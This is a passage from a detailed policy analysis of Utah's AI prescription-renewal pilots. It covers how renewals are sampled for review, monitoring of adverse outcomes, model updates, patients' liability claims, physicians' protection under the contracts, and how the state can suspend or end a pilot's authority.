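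A company can do much better with the same number of reviews by choosing the cases according to risk. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 renewals are for high-risk drugs such as apixaban, and physicians have time to read 100 cases. They could read a random 100, or they could read all 50 high-risk cases and a random 50 of the other 950. The benefit depends on how many of the serious errors involve the high-risk drugs:

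| Share of serious errors involving high-risk drugs | Chance that a random 100 includes the error | Chance that a directed 100 includes the error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 10% | 53% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the high-risk drugs account for no more than their proportionate share of errors, so focusing review on them gains nothing. That pattern of errors is unlikely for drugs that can cause fatal bleeding.

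Physicians still need to review the 50 random cases, because some faults have nothing to do with the drug. For example, the AI might misread one pharmacy's labels. To estimate the error rate for the whole service, the company would have to count each of these cases 19 times, since the 50 represent 950. Otherwise the high-risk drugs would make the service look worse than it is.

The company could also focus reviews on patients over 80, people who take many drugs, or anyone whose answers have changed since the last renewal. Doctronic's contract sets one percentage for all renewals and does not mention risk. For Legion, TechRepublic describes "ongoing sampling and incident-driven audits". An incident-driven audit can reveal what went wrong, but only after somebody connects the incident to the renewal.

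### Harm that turns up somewhere else

Our patient gets 90 days of lisinopril and keeps using her potassium-based salt substitute. Six weeks later, while visiting her sister in another town, she feels weak and her heartbeat is irregular. The emergency department finds that her potassium is dangerously high, treats her and stops the lisinopril. She correctly tells the doctor there that she has taken the drug for six years, so the hospital sends its notes to the doctor who first prescribed it.

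Doctronic never learns what happened to the patient, even though nobody has made an obvious mistake in handling this information. The company sees only that she hasn't come back for another renewal, which would also be true if she had found a new doctor. It truthfully reports no adverse outcome, because its contract requires it to report only those of which it "becomes aware".

Doctors and patients often fail to report such events even when they suspect the drug. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found a median of 94% of reactions missing from the official reporting systems. To report a problem with an AI renewal, a doctor has to suspect the decision to continue the drug as well as the drug itself.

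Some harm never produces an event to report. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned in its April letter that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". A patient whose blood pressure has slowly risen might need a higher dose, but each renewal at the old dose looks like a success. A stroke four years from now would come after the pilot had ended, even with both extensions.

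A known event may still not be the AI's fault. Some people on lisinopril develop high potassium even under excellent care. To find out whether AI renewals cause more of these cases, the state needs to know how often high potassium occurs in similar patients who renew through a clinic.

### What linked records would add

Utah already has much of the information for that comparison. Its Department of Health and Human Services collects insurance claims from many health plans, along with records of hospital and emergency visits. The department could match these to a list of AI renewals and count admissions for bleeding, kidney injury or high potassium in the 90 days after each renewal. It could do the same for patients whose own clinics renewed the same drugs. Tracy Gruber, the health department's commissioner, joined the state's AI taskforce in October, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.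 Her membership should make the comparison easier to arrange.

The comparison would need far more patients than the pilots' early phases provide. If 1 in 200 patients on certain drugs normally goes to hospital with a related problem within 90 days, researchers would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. With fewer patients, they could still detect a very large increase or find individual cases for physicians to review.

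Claims also usually arrive months late and rarely contain blood pressure readings or test results. They omit uninsured people, and a patient who pays cash for a cheap generic like lisinopril may leave no pharmacy claim. Since a 2016 Supreme Court decision, states cannot require employers that fund their own health plans to submit claims. Researchers would also have to adjust for differences between the two groups in age, illness and other drugs.

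Privacy rules affect who can do the matching. Nolla's contract lets the company share patient-level data with auditors vetted by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, but data shared for external validation must be de-identified. Without names, an auditor cannot look up whether patients later went to hospital. The health department could match the records first and then remove the names, if the contract and privacy law allow it. The contract also permits disclosure to a third party the patient chooses, so Nolla could ask patients for consent when they sign up. Patients who agree may differ from those who refuse, but partial outcome data would be much better than none.

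A faster way to monitor individual patients would be to send Doctronic the electronic admission and discharge notices that hospitals already send to many patients' regular doctors. Doctronic could then stop renewing lisinopril for a woman who had just been in hospital with high potassium, and it would have to report the event because it would know about it.

### What audits have found so far

In its reply to the medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) promised "strict monitoring" by the Office and the Division. H.B. 320, the amending law that the Utah Legislature passed this year, requires the Office to "perform regular audits" while an agreement is in force, but it sets no frequency and appropriates no money for them. It uses the state public records law's definition of an audit, a systematic examination of records or procedures. Officials could meet that definition by comparing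 a monthly report with the company's logs, without asking a doctor whether any of the renewals were right.

The Office says in its FAQ that it verifies the key figures in company reports. No audit of any prescribing pilot had been published by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot tell which figures the Office has checked or what it found.

The most detailed official account of the monitoring is a status update on Doctronic that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote about three months after the service started. The Office had received two monthly reports and considered them in "substantial compliance" with the contract. It had agreed with Doctronic to collect safety data first and wait until later to collect data on economic and public health outcomes, including effects on particular groups of patients. That order makes sense when a physician approves everything. But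 the Utah Department of Commerce had announced in January that the pilot would track adherence and cost, and the Office still had only anecdotes about benefits, such as convenience for pharmacists and help in several languages.

The same update covers the outside security test that found potential vulnerabilities, which the Office considered unlikely to harm typical users.

In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the state for having no plans to have the program independently evaluated after launch or to publish the findings. The state has since told the medical board in slides that an independent evaluation has begun, and in May it released Doctronic's early results, though these came from the company's own physicians. No findings from the independent evaluation were public by early December, so the criticism still partly applies.

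In the same slides, the State of Utah lists "third-party validation of reported data" as an improvement to the pilot. This is useful, but a validator can confirm that physicians agreed with 91 of 100 renewals without considering whether they should have. Evaluating the AI would require examining the patients' records and judging the decisions again.

On 5 October, the day Stevens reported on the new pilots, the state announced partnerships with outside evaluators. The Office's FAQ describes them as technical auditing firms and academic health organisations that will review de-identified decision logs and test the guardrails. It does not name them or explain who pays them. The work could grow quickly, because the slides include a request for the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. If the Office approves a quarter of those, it will have about ten more services to audit.

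The Office had to report on the sandbox's findings, participation and outcomes to the legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee before 30 November. In early December, the 2026 report did not appear to be public. On 24 November, the Office posted a draft bill, written with Representative Dave Shallenberger, that gives some idea of the Office's current thinking.

The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of a specific output before it reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an article on a blog about AI in medicine. Checking only a sample, or checking an output after the patient has it, does not count. By that definition, the second and third phases of Utah's own renewal pilots involve no meaningful review. The draft would still allow such systems, but only under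 a mitigation agreement with regular audits. The definition also excludes review by a clinician who has too little time or information to judge the output. This could rule out first-phase review too if a physician approves lisinopril without a recent kidney test.

### When the model changes during a pilot

Monitoring results are harder to interpret if the AI changes. Suppose Doctronic shortens its interview because patients keep abandoning it, and the new version no longer asks about salt substitutes. Physicians who review the conversations may not notice the missing question, so the agreement rate could stay the same while the renewals become less safe.

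A sample would also be slow to reveal the damage. If an update raises serious errors from one to five in every 1,000 renewals, a 10% sample of the next 1,000 has only a 41% chance of including any of the five. A faulty update affects everyone who uses the service, whereas a nurse practitioner's bad habit affects only her patients. Still, freezing the AI for the whole pilot would be a poor solution, because the company could not fix a known fault.

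In its proposal, Doctronic promises "continuous improvement", including using clinical outcomes to train the AI and regularly updating its safety parameters. The contract does not expressly require the company to notify the Office or retest the system when the model changes. The Office's director must approve amendments to the proposal, but the proposal does not name a model or version, so Doctronic could probably replace the model without an amendment.

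All parties must sign any change to Nolla's proposal, which gives the state more control over changes to the treatment pathways if the proposal describes those pathways in detail. Both contracts also call for software integrity checks, but these detect tampering or corruption and cannot show whether an authorised update has made the AI's decisions worse. The state's summary of the Legion agreement mentions no rule on updates.

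The AI can also become less accurate even if no one updates it, which engineers call drift. This can happen because guidelines change, new drugs create new interactions, or older or sicker patients start using the service. The state's slides for the medical board include drift assessment and adverse-outcome monitoring in one of its "long-term regulatory hypotheses", which suggests that the state does not yet have a full system for either.

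The FDA has a more developed method for planned updates, the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. Before the product goes on sale, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what results the new version must achieve, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, a maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might get permission to retrain it on more scans if the new version performs at least as well on a fixed set of test images. The company would normally have to apply again if it wanted the software to recommend drugs too.

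These plans apply only to devices that go through FDA review, but Utah could write a similar plan into its agreements. The plan might let the company add a safety question immediately and notify the Office afterwards, but require approval before lowering a threshold for escalation. Before any major update, the new version would have to handle a fixed set of past cases and simulated patients correctly. The company would have to keep some of these test cases out of its training data, or the AI could pass by learning the answers. Once the new version passed, physicians would approve its first few hundred renewals before the prescriptions went to pharmacies.

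Nonalgorithmic reports that the November draft bill would require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool they run. The state would enforce this through a facility's licence, so the rule probably would not apply to a company that renews prescriptions through its own website. Doctronic's log would be more useful if it recorded the version used for every renewal. Then, if someone discovered that the salt question had been missing for three weeks in March, the company could find and call every patient on lisinopril who had renewed in those weeks.

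## Who answers when a patient is harmed

Suppose a 74-year-old man takes apixaban to reduce his risk of a stroke from an irregular heartbeat. His stools have been black for a week, which can mean bleeding in the gut, but he blames his iron tablets. He asks Doctronic to renew the apixaban during the pilot's final phase, and no physician reads the conversation. The AI renews the prescription for another 90 days. Ten days later he collapses and spends a week in hospital.

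The man can seek compensation through a lawsuit or arbitration. The Division can discipline a licensed clinician, for example by restricting her licence. That doesn't compensate him, but it may protect other patients. Doctronic also answers to the state under its contract. These processes are separate, so a doctor might pay a settlement and keep her licence, or a company might leave the pilot without paying anyone.

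### Whom the patient could sue

To win a malpractice case, the man has to show that a clinician owed him a duty of care, did worse than a reasonable clinician would have, and injured him as a result. He has several possible defendants:

| Defendant | Likely claim | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The physician named on the prescription | She let the AI renew a dangerous drug in her name without a proper check for bleeding | She never saw the case and reasonably relied on a system the state had allowed |
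| Her medical group | It must answer for her negligence, or it adopted a poor protocol | She was not negligent, and software is not an employee |
| Doctronic | It designed or ran the AI carelessly, or sold a defective product | The physician practised medicine, not the company; software is not a product; the patient left out a symptom |
| The pharmacy | The pharmacist should have questioned the renewal | The renewal looked normal |
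| The state | It approved an unsafe pilot | Utah law generally makes the state immune from claims over its approvals |

The physician would have trouble denying that the harmed patient was hers. Under Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, each renewal "constitutes the practice of medicine by that physician", whether or not she reviews it. The patient would still have to show what she did wrong. She may have approved a protocol that left out questions about bleeding, or allowed her name to be used without finding out what the AI asks patients.

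A patient suing Doctronic for product liability would not have to prove carelessness, but would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such a claim over the Character.AI chatbot go ahead.

Both sides could quote the state on what a reasonable clinician does. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board wrote that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making". The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day that the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care". That reply would do little to help Doctronic here, because the department based it on a physician reviewing every renewal.

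The best evidence would probably be Doctronic's log of the conversation, which is more evidence than most patients have after a clinic renews a drug by phone. If the AI never asked about black stools, a question the Office had proposed in May, the case against the company looks strong. If it asked and he said no, Doctronic would blame him.

Utah courts divide fault among everyone responsible, and each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose the damages are $500,000 and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to Doctronic, 20% to the physician and 20% to the patient. Doctronic owes the patient $300,000 and the physician owes $100,000. If Doctronic is bankrupt and uninsured, the physician does not have to cover Doctronic's share. The patient gets nothing if the jury assigns him half the fault.

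### Doctronic's terms of service

When *JAMA Health Forum* published *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* in March, Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for the AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected in its May memorandum to a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section of the terms denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200.

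The Office reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause without replacing it, and removing both the denial of a doctor–patient relationship and the cap for renewals. Courts often refuse to enforce advance waivers of malpractice claims, so the clause might have failed, but it might still have discouraged injured patients who read it from calling a lawyer.

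The Office also wanted changes to related sections. A later copy of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* keeps the old numbering and shows what two of them covered. One barred people from relying on the service without a physician's prompt review, so a patient who used the AI as the pilot intended could have broken it. The other concerned having a primary care physician.

Officials could have caught all this earlier, since the Utah Office of AI Policy collects the customer agreement before anyone signs. If Doctronic signed in 2025, the Office did not object until more than six months later.

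Doctronic has since made most of the changes. For Utah renewals, the current terms accept a physician–patient relationship and drop both the malpractice disclaimer and the $200 cap. Some obstacles remain:

- Doctronic limits its total liability for renewals to whatever its insurance, or its medical group's, covers. It also still excludes punitive and consequential damages as far as the law allows.
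- The man must take most claims against Doctronic to private arbitration, where there is no jury, and cannot join a class action. He can opt out of arbitration by writing to a San Francisco address within 30 days of first registering or agreeing to the terms. If he signed up on the day of this renewal, he would leave hospital with about 13 days to do it.
- If he knowingly hid the bleeding, Doctronic could ask him to cover some of its losses from the claim. He honestly blamed his iron tablets, so this should not apply to him.

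The arbitration clause covers disputes with "the Company", which means Doctronic, Inc., so the man might have to arbitrate against Doctronic while suing the physician and the pharmacy in court. In each proceeding, a defendant could blame someone who was not a party to it. Utah bars health care providers from refusing care just because a patient will not agree to arbitrate, but Doctronic's terms invoke federal arbitration law, which can override state rules.

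The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that patients keep all their traditional legal remedies. The mitigation agreement does not change those remedies, but the company's terms restrict how patients can use them. The Office did not object to arbitration in its memorandum.

### The insurance requirement

The Office says in the same FAQ that companies must either self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that "explicitly covers AI-initiated clinical risks" before they enrol anyone. An ordinary malpractice policy insures clinicians for their own negligence, so an insurer might refuse to pay when no clinician made the decision.

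The signed Doctronic contract has no insurance clause, though it requires adequate financial resources and lets the Office add safeguards. Doctronic's patient-facing *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* states that the program carries malpractice insurance. The terms of service do not state the policy's limits, so patients agree to a cap without knowing its amount.

Physicians commonly carry insurance with limits of $1 million per claim and $3 million per year. Those limits may suit a doctor who makes occasional, unrelated mistakes, but a faulty software update could harm many people in the same week. If ten patients on apixaban each suffered $500,000 in losses, the claims would total $5 million. A company with a $3 million limit could argue that its terms let it leave the other $2 million unpaid.

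If Doctronic insured itself instead of holding a policy, it is unclear what limit its terms would impose, and patients who won their claims would depend on a young company still having money to pay them. Many malpractice policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, but Utah patients generally have two years after discovering a malpractice injury to sue, up to four years after the error. The Office should therefore require coverage that continues after a pilot closes.

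### Can the state discipline the named physician?

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says every prescription goes out under the licence of a physician, the prescriber of record, whose name and identifier appear on it. Paragraph D of Schedule A in the contract the Office published gives that physician unusual protection.

| | The Office's FAQ | Paragraph D |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands behind the renewal | "an overseeing, licensed human physician" | Any provider who works for Doctronic and acts "solely by being the named prescriber" |
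| Contact with the case | The physician approves it directly or through a protocol | The provider has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider |
| Licensing standards | "untouched" | The Division will not enforce listed rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct |

Paragraph D is not even limited to physicians. It also lists the conduct rules for nurses, psychologists, physician assistants and naturopaths.

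Physicians in the pilot needed some protection. Utah's definition of unlawful conduct, partly reprinted in a 2023 bill from the Utah Legislature, includes letting someone else use one's licence and helping to issue a prescription without authority to prescribe. A physician who put her name on AI renewals might do both just by taking part. But paragraph D also covers the general rules on unprofessional conduct, which include gross negligence. The Division could have promised not to treat participation itself as a violation while keeping its power to discipline a physician who took part recklessly.

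The clause also gives physicians a bad incentive. Suppose the named physician happens to see the man's conversation and wonders about his iron tablets. If she phones him, she has interacted with a patient and may lose the protection she would arguably keep by doing nothing.

The Office could defend its FAQ on three grounds. The standards are still law, even if the Division has promised not to enforce them in these cases. The physician remains accountable in the sense that the man can still sue her. The protection also matters little in the first phase, when a physician who reviews a renewal has more than a nominal role.

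These arguments are weaker once the AI renews drugs without review. Approval then depends on the physicians' protocol. A physician who set that protocol has done more than supply a name, so paragraph D arguably does not protect her. If the named physician did not set it, she is protected, but she has not approved the renewal in the way the FAQ describes.

Doctronic's terms now suggest a smaller role for physicians. An earlier revised version described renewals as "under the supervision and on the authority of" a physician. The current terms drop that phrase and call physicians "named prescribers", though they still refer to the physician's protocol.

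A later amendment could have removed the conflict. The Office's list of changes to the Doctronic contract does not include paragraph D, but the list may be incomplete. The FAQ also covers newer agreements, which may lack such a clause. The Utah Department of Commerce says the Legion agreement waives some enforcement over the use of AI but does not waive liability to patients. The Department does not mention special protection for physicians.

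Based on the published texts, the Office is right that patients can still sue. But its statement that licensing standards are "untouched" is misleading in Doctronic's case, because a standard that the Division has promised not to enforce does much less to protect patients. The Office should narrow paragraph D or, if it has already narrowed it, publish the amendment.

### What Doctronic owes the state

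Doctronic's contract makes it "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. The company must report harm and cover the Office's and the Division's losses if someone sues them over the renewals. If it breaches its obligations, the Office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement ends and the Division can pursue the company in the usual way.

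An injury does not prove that Doctronic breached the contract. If the company followed its proposal exactly and the AI renewed the man's apixaban anyway, the Division's promise not to enforce the licensing law would still apply. The contract also sets no fine for harming a patient and does not require the company to compensate him, so complaining to the Office would not get his hospital bill paid.

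### When physicians answer for other prescribers

Under vicarious liability, a clinic that employs a nurse practitioner normally has to pay for harm caused by her negligence at work, even if the clinic did nothing wrong. A physician who collaborates with her but does not employ her is usually liable only for his own mistakes, such as ignoring her call about a bleeding patient. The rules vary, and older state laws often made supervising physicians responsible for everything their physician assistants did.

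Texas has a rule that resembles paragraph D. A physician there is not liable for a prescription written by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant solely because he signed the agreement that let them prescribe. The rule does not protect him if he had reason to believe the prescriber was not competent. Paragraph D has no such explicit exception, though the Division could argue that a physician who knew about a fault in the AI was not relying on it.

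The Texas rule is also easier to justify. It limits lawsuits against the physician, but the nurse practitioner who made the mistake has her own licence and usually has insurance, either her own or her employer's. The patient can sue her and the state can discipline her. When Utah agrees not to discipline the physician named on an AI renewal, there may be no other licensed person who made the decision.

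The usual form of vicarious liability would not help the man, because it holds an employer liable for a person's negligence, and software cannot be negligent in the legal sense. He would have to show that Doctronic itself was careless or that its product was defective.

### A company that accepted liability for its AI

IDx-DR checks people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first AI system to make such a diagnosis without a specialist interpreting the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers her to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. In its main trial, with 819 usable results, it detected 87% of people with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 91% of the rest.

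The company now called Digital Diagnostics, which sells its retinal imaging system as LumineticsCore, accepted liability for the system's errors as long as clinics used it according to its label, and took out malpractice insurance. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, argued that a family doctor who cannot read retinal images should not be liable for software that reads them for her. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a similar position, that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage this liability and must accept it.

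An injured patient would still have to prove her case, and the company does not promise to pay if a clinic takes the photographs wrongly or ignores a referral. Accepting liability is also easier for reading an image than for a renewal, because an expert can later check the software's reading against the same photograph, while a renewal depends on what the patient said and what the AI asked.

Doctronic could still make a comparable promise by accepting responsibility for every renewal that no physician reviewed, unless the patient knowingly gave false information. Its terms no longer disclaim malpractice, but they describe the renewal as the physician's practice of medicine, so the company could argue that the physician should pay.

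### A name without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its maker. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber. The driver could have braked, whereas the physician named on the man's apixaban prescription had no comparable chance to intervene.

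Paragraph D protects her from some of this blame, but not from lawsuits. If an insurer settles a malpractice claim on her behalf, it must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record that hospitals check when they give doctors privileges. That report could stay on her record for the rest of her career, even though she never read the conversation that led to the claim. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physician groups including the American Medical Association have raised concerns about accountability in the pilot.

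The Office replies that every order has "an accountable practitioner" because a physician is named on it. The man therefore has someone else to sue if Doctronic fails, and that physician is probably insured. A physician who could be sued also has a reason to refuse to lend her name to a bad system, and a company that cannot find willing physicians would have to improve the system.

That pressure works only if the named physician can find out how the AI performs. Doctronic's contract does not give her a right to see the AI's error rate, change its questions or stop it. The contract also does not limit how many renewals can carry her name, so in a large service even a rare error could put her name on several dangerous prescriptions a month.

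A better arrangement would let the named doctor read the logs and suspend renewals of any drug, and would require Doctronic to pay claims arising from renewals she did not review. Patients would still have a named doctor, and she would have some control over the renewals issued in her name. But using those powers would make her more than a named prescriber, so paragraph D as written might no longer protect her.

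## How authority is suspended, narrowed or ended

The woman in rural Utah could lose AI renewals of her lisinopril in several ways. Doctronic's agreement could expire, or the Office could end it early. The Office could also suspend the service for a month while it investigated a fault, or keep the service open but require a physician to approve every renewal again. It could also remove only lisinopril from the formulary.

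### Utah's rules for withdrawing authority

| Method | Effect | Utah's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Authority ends on a set date unless the Office extends it | 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions |
| Termination | Authority ends early and permanently | The Office may terminate at any time and for any reason |
| Suspension | Authority stops for a while and may resume | No separate procedure in the statute or Doctronic's contract |
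| Return to full review | The AI keeps working, but a physician approves each decision | Automatic for Nolla Health and Expect Fitness after a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure |
| Narrowing | The AI keeps its authority over fewer drugs, patients or acts | The Office can require changes, and has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list |

Under Utah's current statute, a company must request an extension at least 30 days before its term ends, and the Office must answer before the term ends. The statute does not extend an agreement by default if the Office fails to answer.

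Part of the sandbox law may expire during a pilot. The electronic text of Utah's H.B. 320 lists 1 July 2027 as the end date for several sections, including the one on extensions. Unless lawmakers renew them, Nolla's one-year pilot could continue for about three months after they expire.

Termination is much quicker. Under the contract published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, either Doctronic or the Office can end the agreement by giving notice, which can be an email, and Doctronic loses its protection when it receives the notice. The contract does not give the Division the same power, although the Division promised not to enforce the licensing laws. There is also a slower route for breaches that first lets the company propose a fix.

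The documents are less clear about temporary suspension. The Office can prescribe extra safeguards, which would presumably include a temporary halt. Doctronic might object that a total halt is more than a safeguard, but it would gain little by arguing because the Office could terminate instead.

Nolla and Expect Fitness return to full review automatically, without an official having to act. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does not explain in its FAQ what a company must show before its AI can work without prior review again. Doctronic's older contract does not include an automatic return to full review.

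### What happened when Doctronic's first term ended?

Doctronic's 12-month agreement began on 24 October 2025, when the last party signed. The company had until about 24 September 2026 to request an extension, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy then had a month to answer. No decision was public by early December. In its undated FAQ, the Office says only that any continuation past October 2026 is "a decision this office has to make".

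The pilot has probably continued. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (19 November 2026) describes the service as available, and on 1 December the blog said the service "runs under" a mitigation agreement. The blog may not have checked the dates, so this is not strong evidence. The Office may have granted an extension without announcing it, or the parties may have signed a new agreement. If they did neither, the Division's promise has lapsed. Doctronic's physicians could still prescribe under their own licences, as they do after a video visit, but the AI could no longer authorise renewals.

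The maximum length of an extended pilot is also unclear. Doctronic's contract allows one extension, which would run to October 2027. If the parties amended the contract to allow a second extension, the pilot could perhaps continue until October 2028.

The Office had nine months of results to consider. Nonalgorithmic, citing the Utah public radio station KUER, reports that Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September and that the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. Ten volunteer clinicians were checking the company's data for the state.

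If "completed" means that a pharmacy filled the prescription, at most two medication groups could have reached the 250 prescriptions needed to leave the first phase. The low numbers are a good reason to extend the test, because the state has learned little about most of the drugs, but they could also be a reason to stop if they mean that few people want the service. The 13 disputed renewals are also hard to weigh, because the contract does not specify how many would count against an extension.

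### How a clinician loses a licence

In Utah, the Division must normally tell a nurse practitioner the charges against her and offer her a hearing before it suspends or revokes her licence. State law lets her keep the licence unless the state proves a reason to take it away. Courts treat that kind of entitlement as property, so the Constitution requires a fair procedure.

Utah's administrative procedure law lets the Division issue an order before formal proceedings begin if there is a serious and immediate danger to the public. The order can go no further than the danger requires, and the Division must then start formal proceedings without unnecessary delay. The US Supreme Court accepted this sequence in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), which involved a harness racing trainer whose horse had failed a drug test. New York could suspend his licence before a hearing, but it had to give him a prompt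 one afterwards.

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issues the federal registrations that clinicians need to prescribe controlled substances, and it has its own procedure for withdrawing them. It normally has to state its grounds and give the clinician at least 30 days' notice of a hearing. It can suspend a registration immediately if there is an imminent danger, which since 2016 has meant a substantial likelihood that death, serious injury or drug abuse will occur without the suspension. A doctor who loses only her registration can still prescribe drugs that aren't controlled, such as lisinopril, so the DEA has only narrowed her authority.

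These protections make sense for someone who has trained for years and could lose their livelihood over a false accusation. A company joining the sandbox knows that the state can end the arrangement. The statute rules out any expectation of "a property right or license", which makes it very hard for a company to demand a hearing.

Utah could find it harder to withdraw an AI's authority to prescribe if it made that authority permanent. Utah's slides for the medical board list "physician licensure" as one possible long-term model, in which the FDA would evaluate training, the state would monitor a "digital residency" and the Division would handle continuing enforcement. The holder of such a licence could probably insist on a hearing before losing it, unless lawmakers made the licence revocable at will.

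### Does easy revocation make a risky grant acceptable?

Officials can reasonably allow a pilot they can stop, even if they would refuse to approve it permanently. But the power to stop a pilot prevents harm only after someone has noticed a problem. Suppose a fault causes ten serious errors a month, officials take three months to notice it, and a hearing would take another six. Terminating the pilot by email would prevent the 60 errors that would otherwise occur before the hearing ended, but not the 30 that occurred before officials noticed the fault.

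Being able to end an AI's authority easily is most useful when harm shows up quickly, as bleeding on apixaban often does. It offers less protection against slow kidney damage, which could take a year to notice, and it does not help the patients whose injuries revealed the fault.

Hearings can cause long delays. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that the manufacturer run another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit. The agency proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but the company contested this, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

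Regulators with quicker powers sometimes use them. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits with immediate effect, citing safety and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting information about its technology. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, a restriction much like Utah's return to full physician review.

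The Cruise crash was dramatic and on video, so it drew attention that a woman whose potassium rises after an AI renews her prescription would not. The officials who would have to stop the pilot are also the ones who approved it. Utah has not publicly terminated a prescribing agreement, but this is weak evidence that officials are reluctant to do so, because no serious injury from the pilots has become public either.

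Approvals also tend to expand. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford's Michelle Mello warned about "scope creep" after officials approve a first use of AI. Each new drug or company gives more people a reason to oppose a shutdown.

Some supporters of AI want to make restrictions harder to impose. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would require a supermajority vote for any rule restricting AI's scope of practice. The institute argues that this would stop doctors from using regulation to protect their business. That concern is fair, given how long physicians' groups have fought independent practice by nurse practitioners. But the requirement would also let a minority block a restriction that the safety data supported. A state that adopted it could no longer justify a risky grant of authority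 on the grounds that the grant would be easy to revoke.

### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter recommending that the state immediately suspend Doctronic's program "pending further discussion". The letter lists the signers as eight physicians and three physician assistants, though Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) described all 11 as doctors.

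The board objected that renewing a drug requires a fresh assessment of the patient. Alan Smith, its chair, later told Perrone, speaking for himself, that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their health or circumstances have changed. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live, and it wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal before launch. It supported the legislature's wish to explore AI and offered to help.

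The directors of the Office and the Division refused the next day. In their reply, published by the Utah Department of Commerce, they said the pilot was in its first phase, in which a licensed physician reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and that Zach Boyd, the Office's director, had explained the safeguards at the board's March meeting. In a footnote, they accused the board members of sidestepping the state's open meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting. The department also argued that the law had not required it to consult the board, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

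The department was probably right about the law. The statute directs the Office to consult the relevant agencies, and the relevant agency here is the Division, which the board only advises. The board also never mentioned in its letter that physicians were approving every renewal, which was a serious omission.

Physician review was a weaker reason for the state to refuse suspension than it appeared, because experiments on automation bias suggest that reviewers often miss errors. That reason will also no longer apply once renewals go to pharmacies before a physician has seen them. The directors promised to discuss the pilot's progress with the board, but they did not promise to reconsider suspension before the second phase.

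A short suspension would have done patients little harm. The AI completed fewer than 600 requests in nine months, so a month's pause might have affected several dozen. The pause might not have prevented much harm either, because a physician was checking every case. The more important question was whether the profession's own board would have any say before the AI gained more independence.

Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* quotes Doctronic as saying it remained focused on "safe, evidence-based expansion of routine care access". On 13 May the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen wrote to Boyd in support of suspension, but the pilot continued.

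The board did gain some influence by setting up an AI working group, which meets regularly with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and is now included in the Office's review of new clinical proposals. The Office's FAQ describes the board as "well placed to tell us where a pilot's oversight is thin", a warmer description than the one in the April footnote. The group can give feedback and suggest experts, but the FAQ does not give it the power to veto or suspend a pilot.

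### How three programmes for human clinicians ended

In 1991 the US Defense Department, as Congress had directed, began training military psychologists to prescribe psychiatric drugs. Ten completed the programme. A panel from the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology followed their work and reported in 1998 that all ten had performed well and that it knew of no harm to patients from their prescribing. The panel considered them weaker than psychiatrists on general medicine, but found that they knew when to ask for help.

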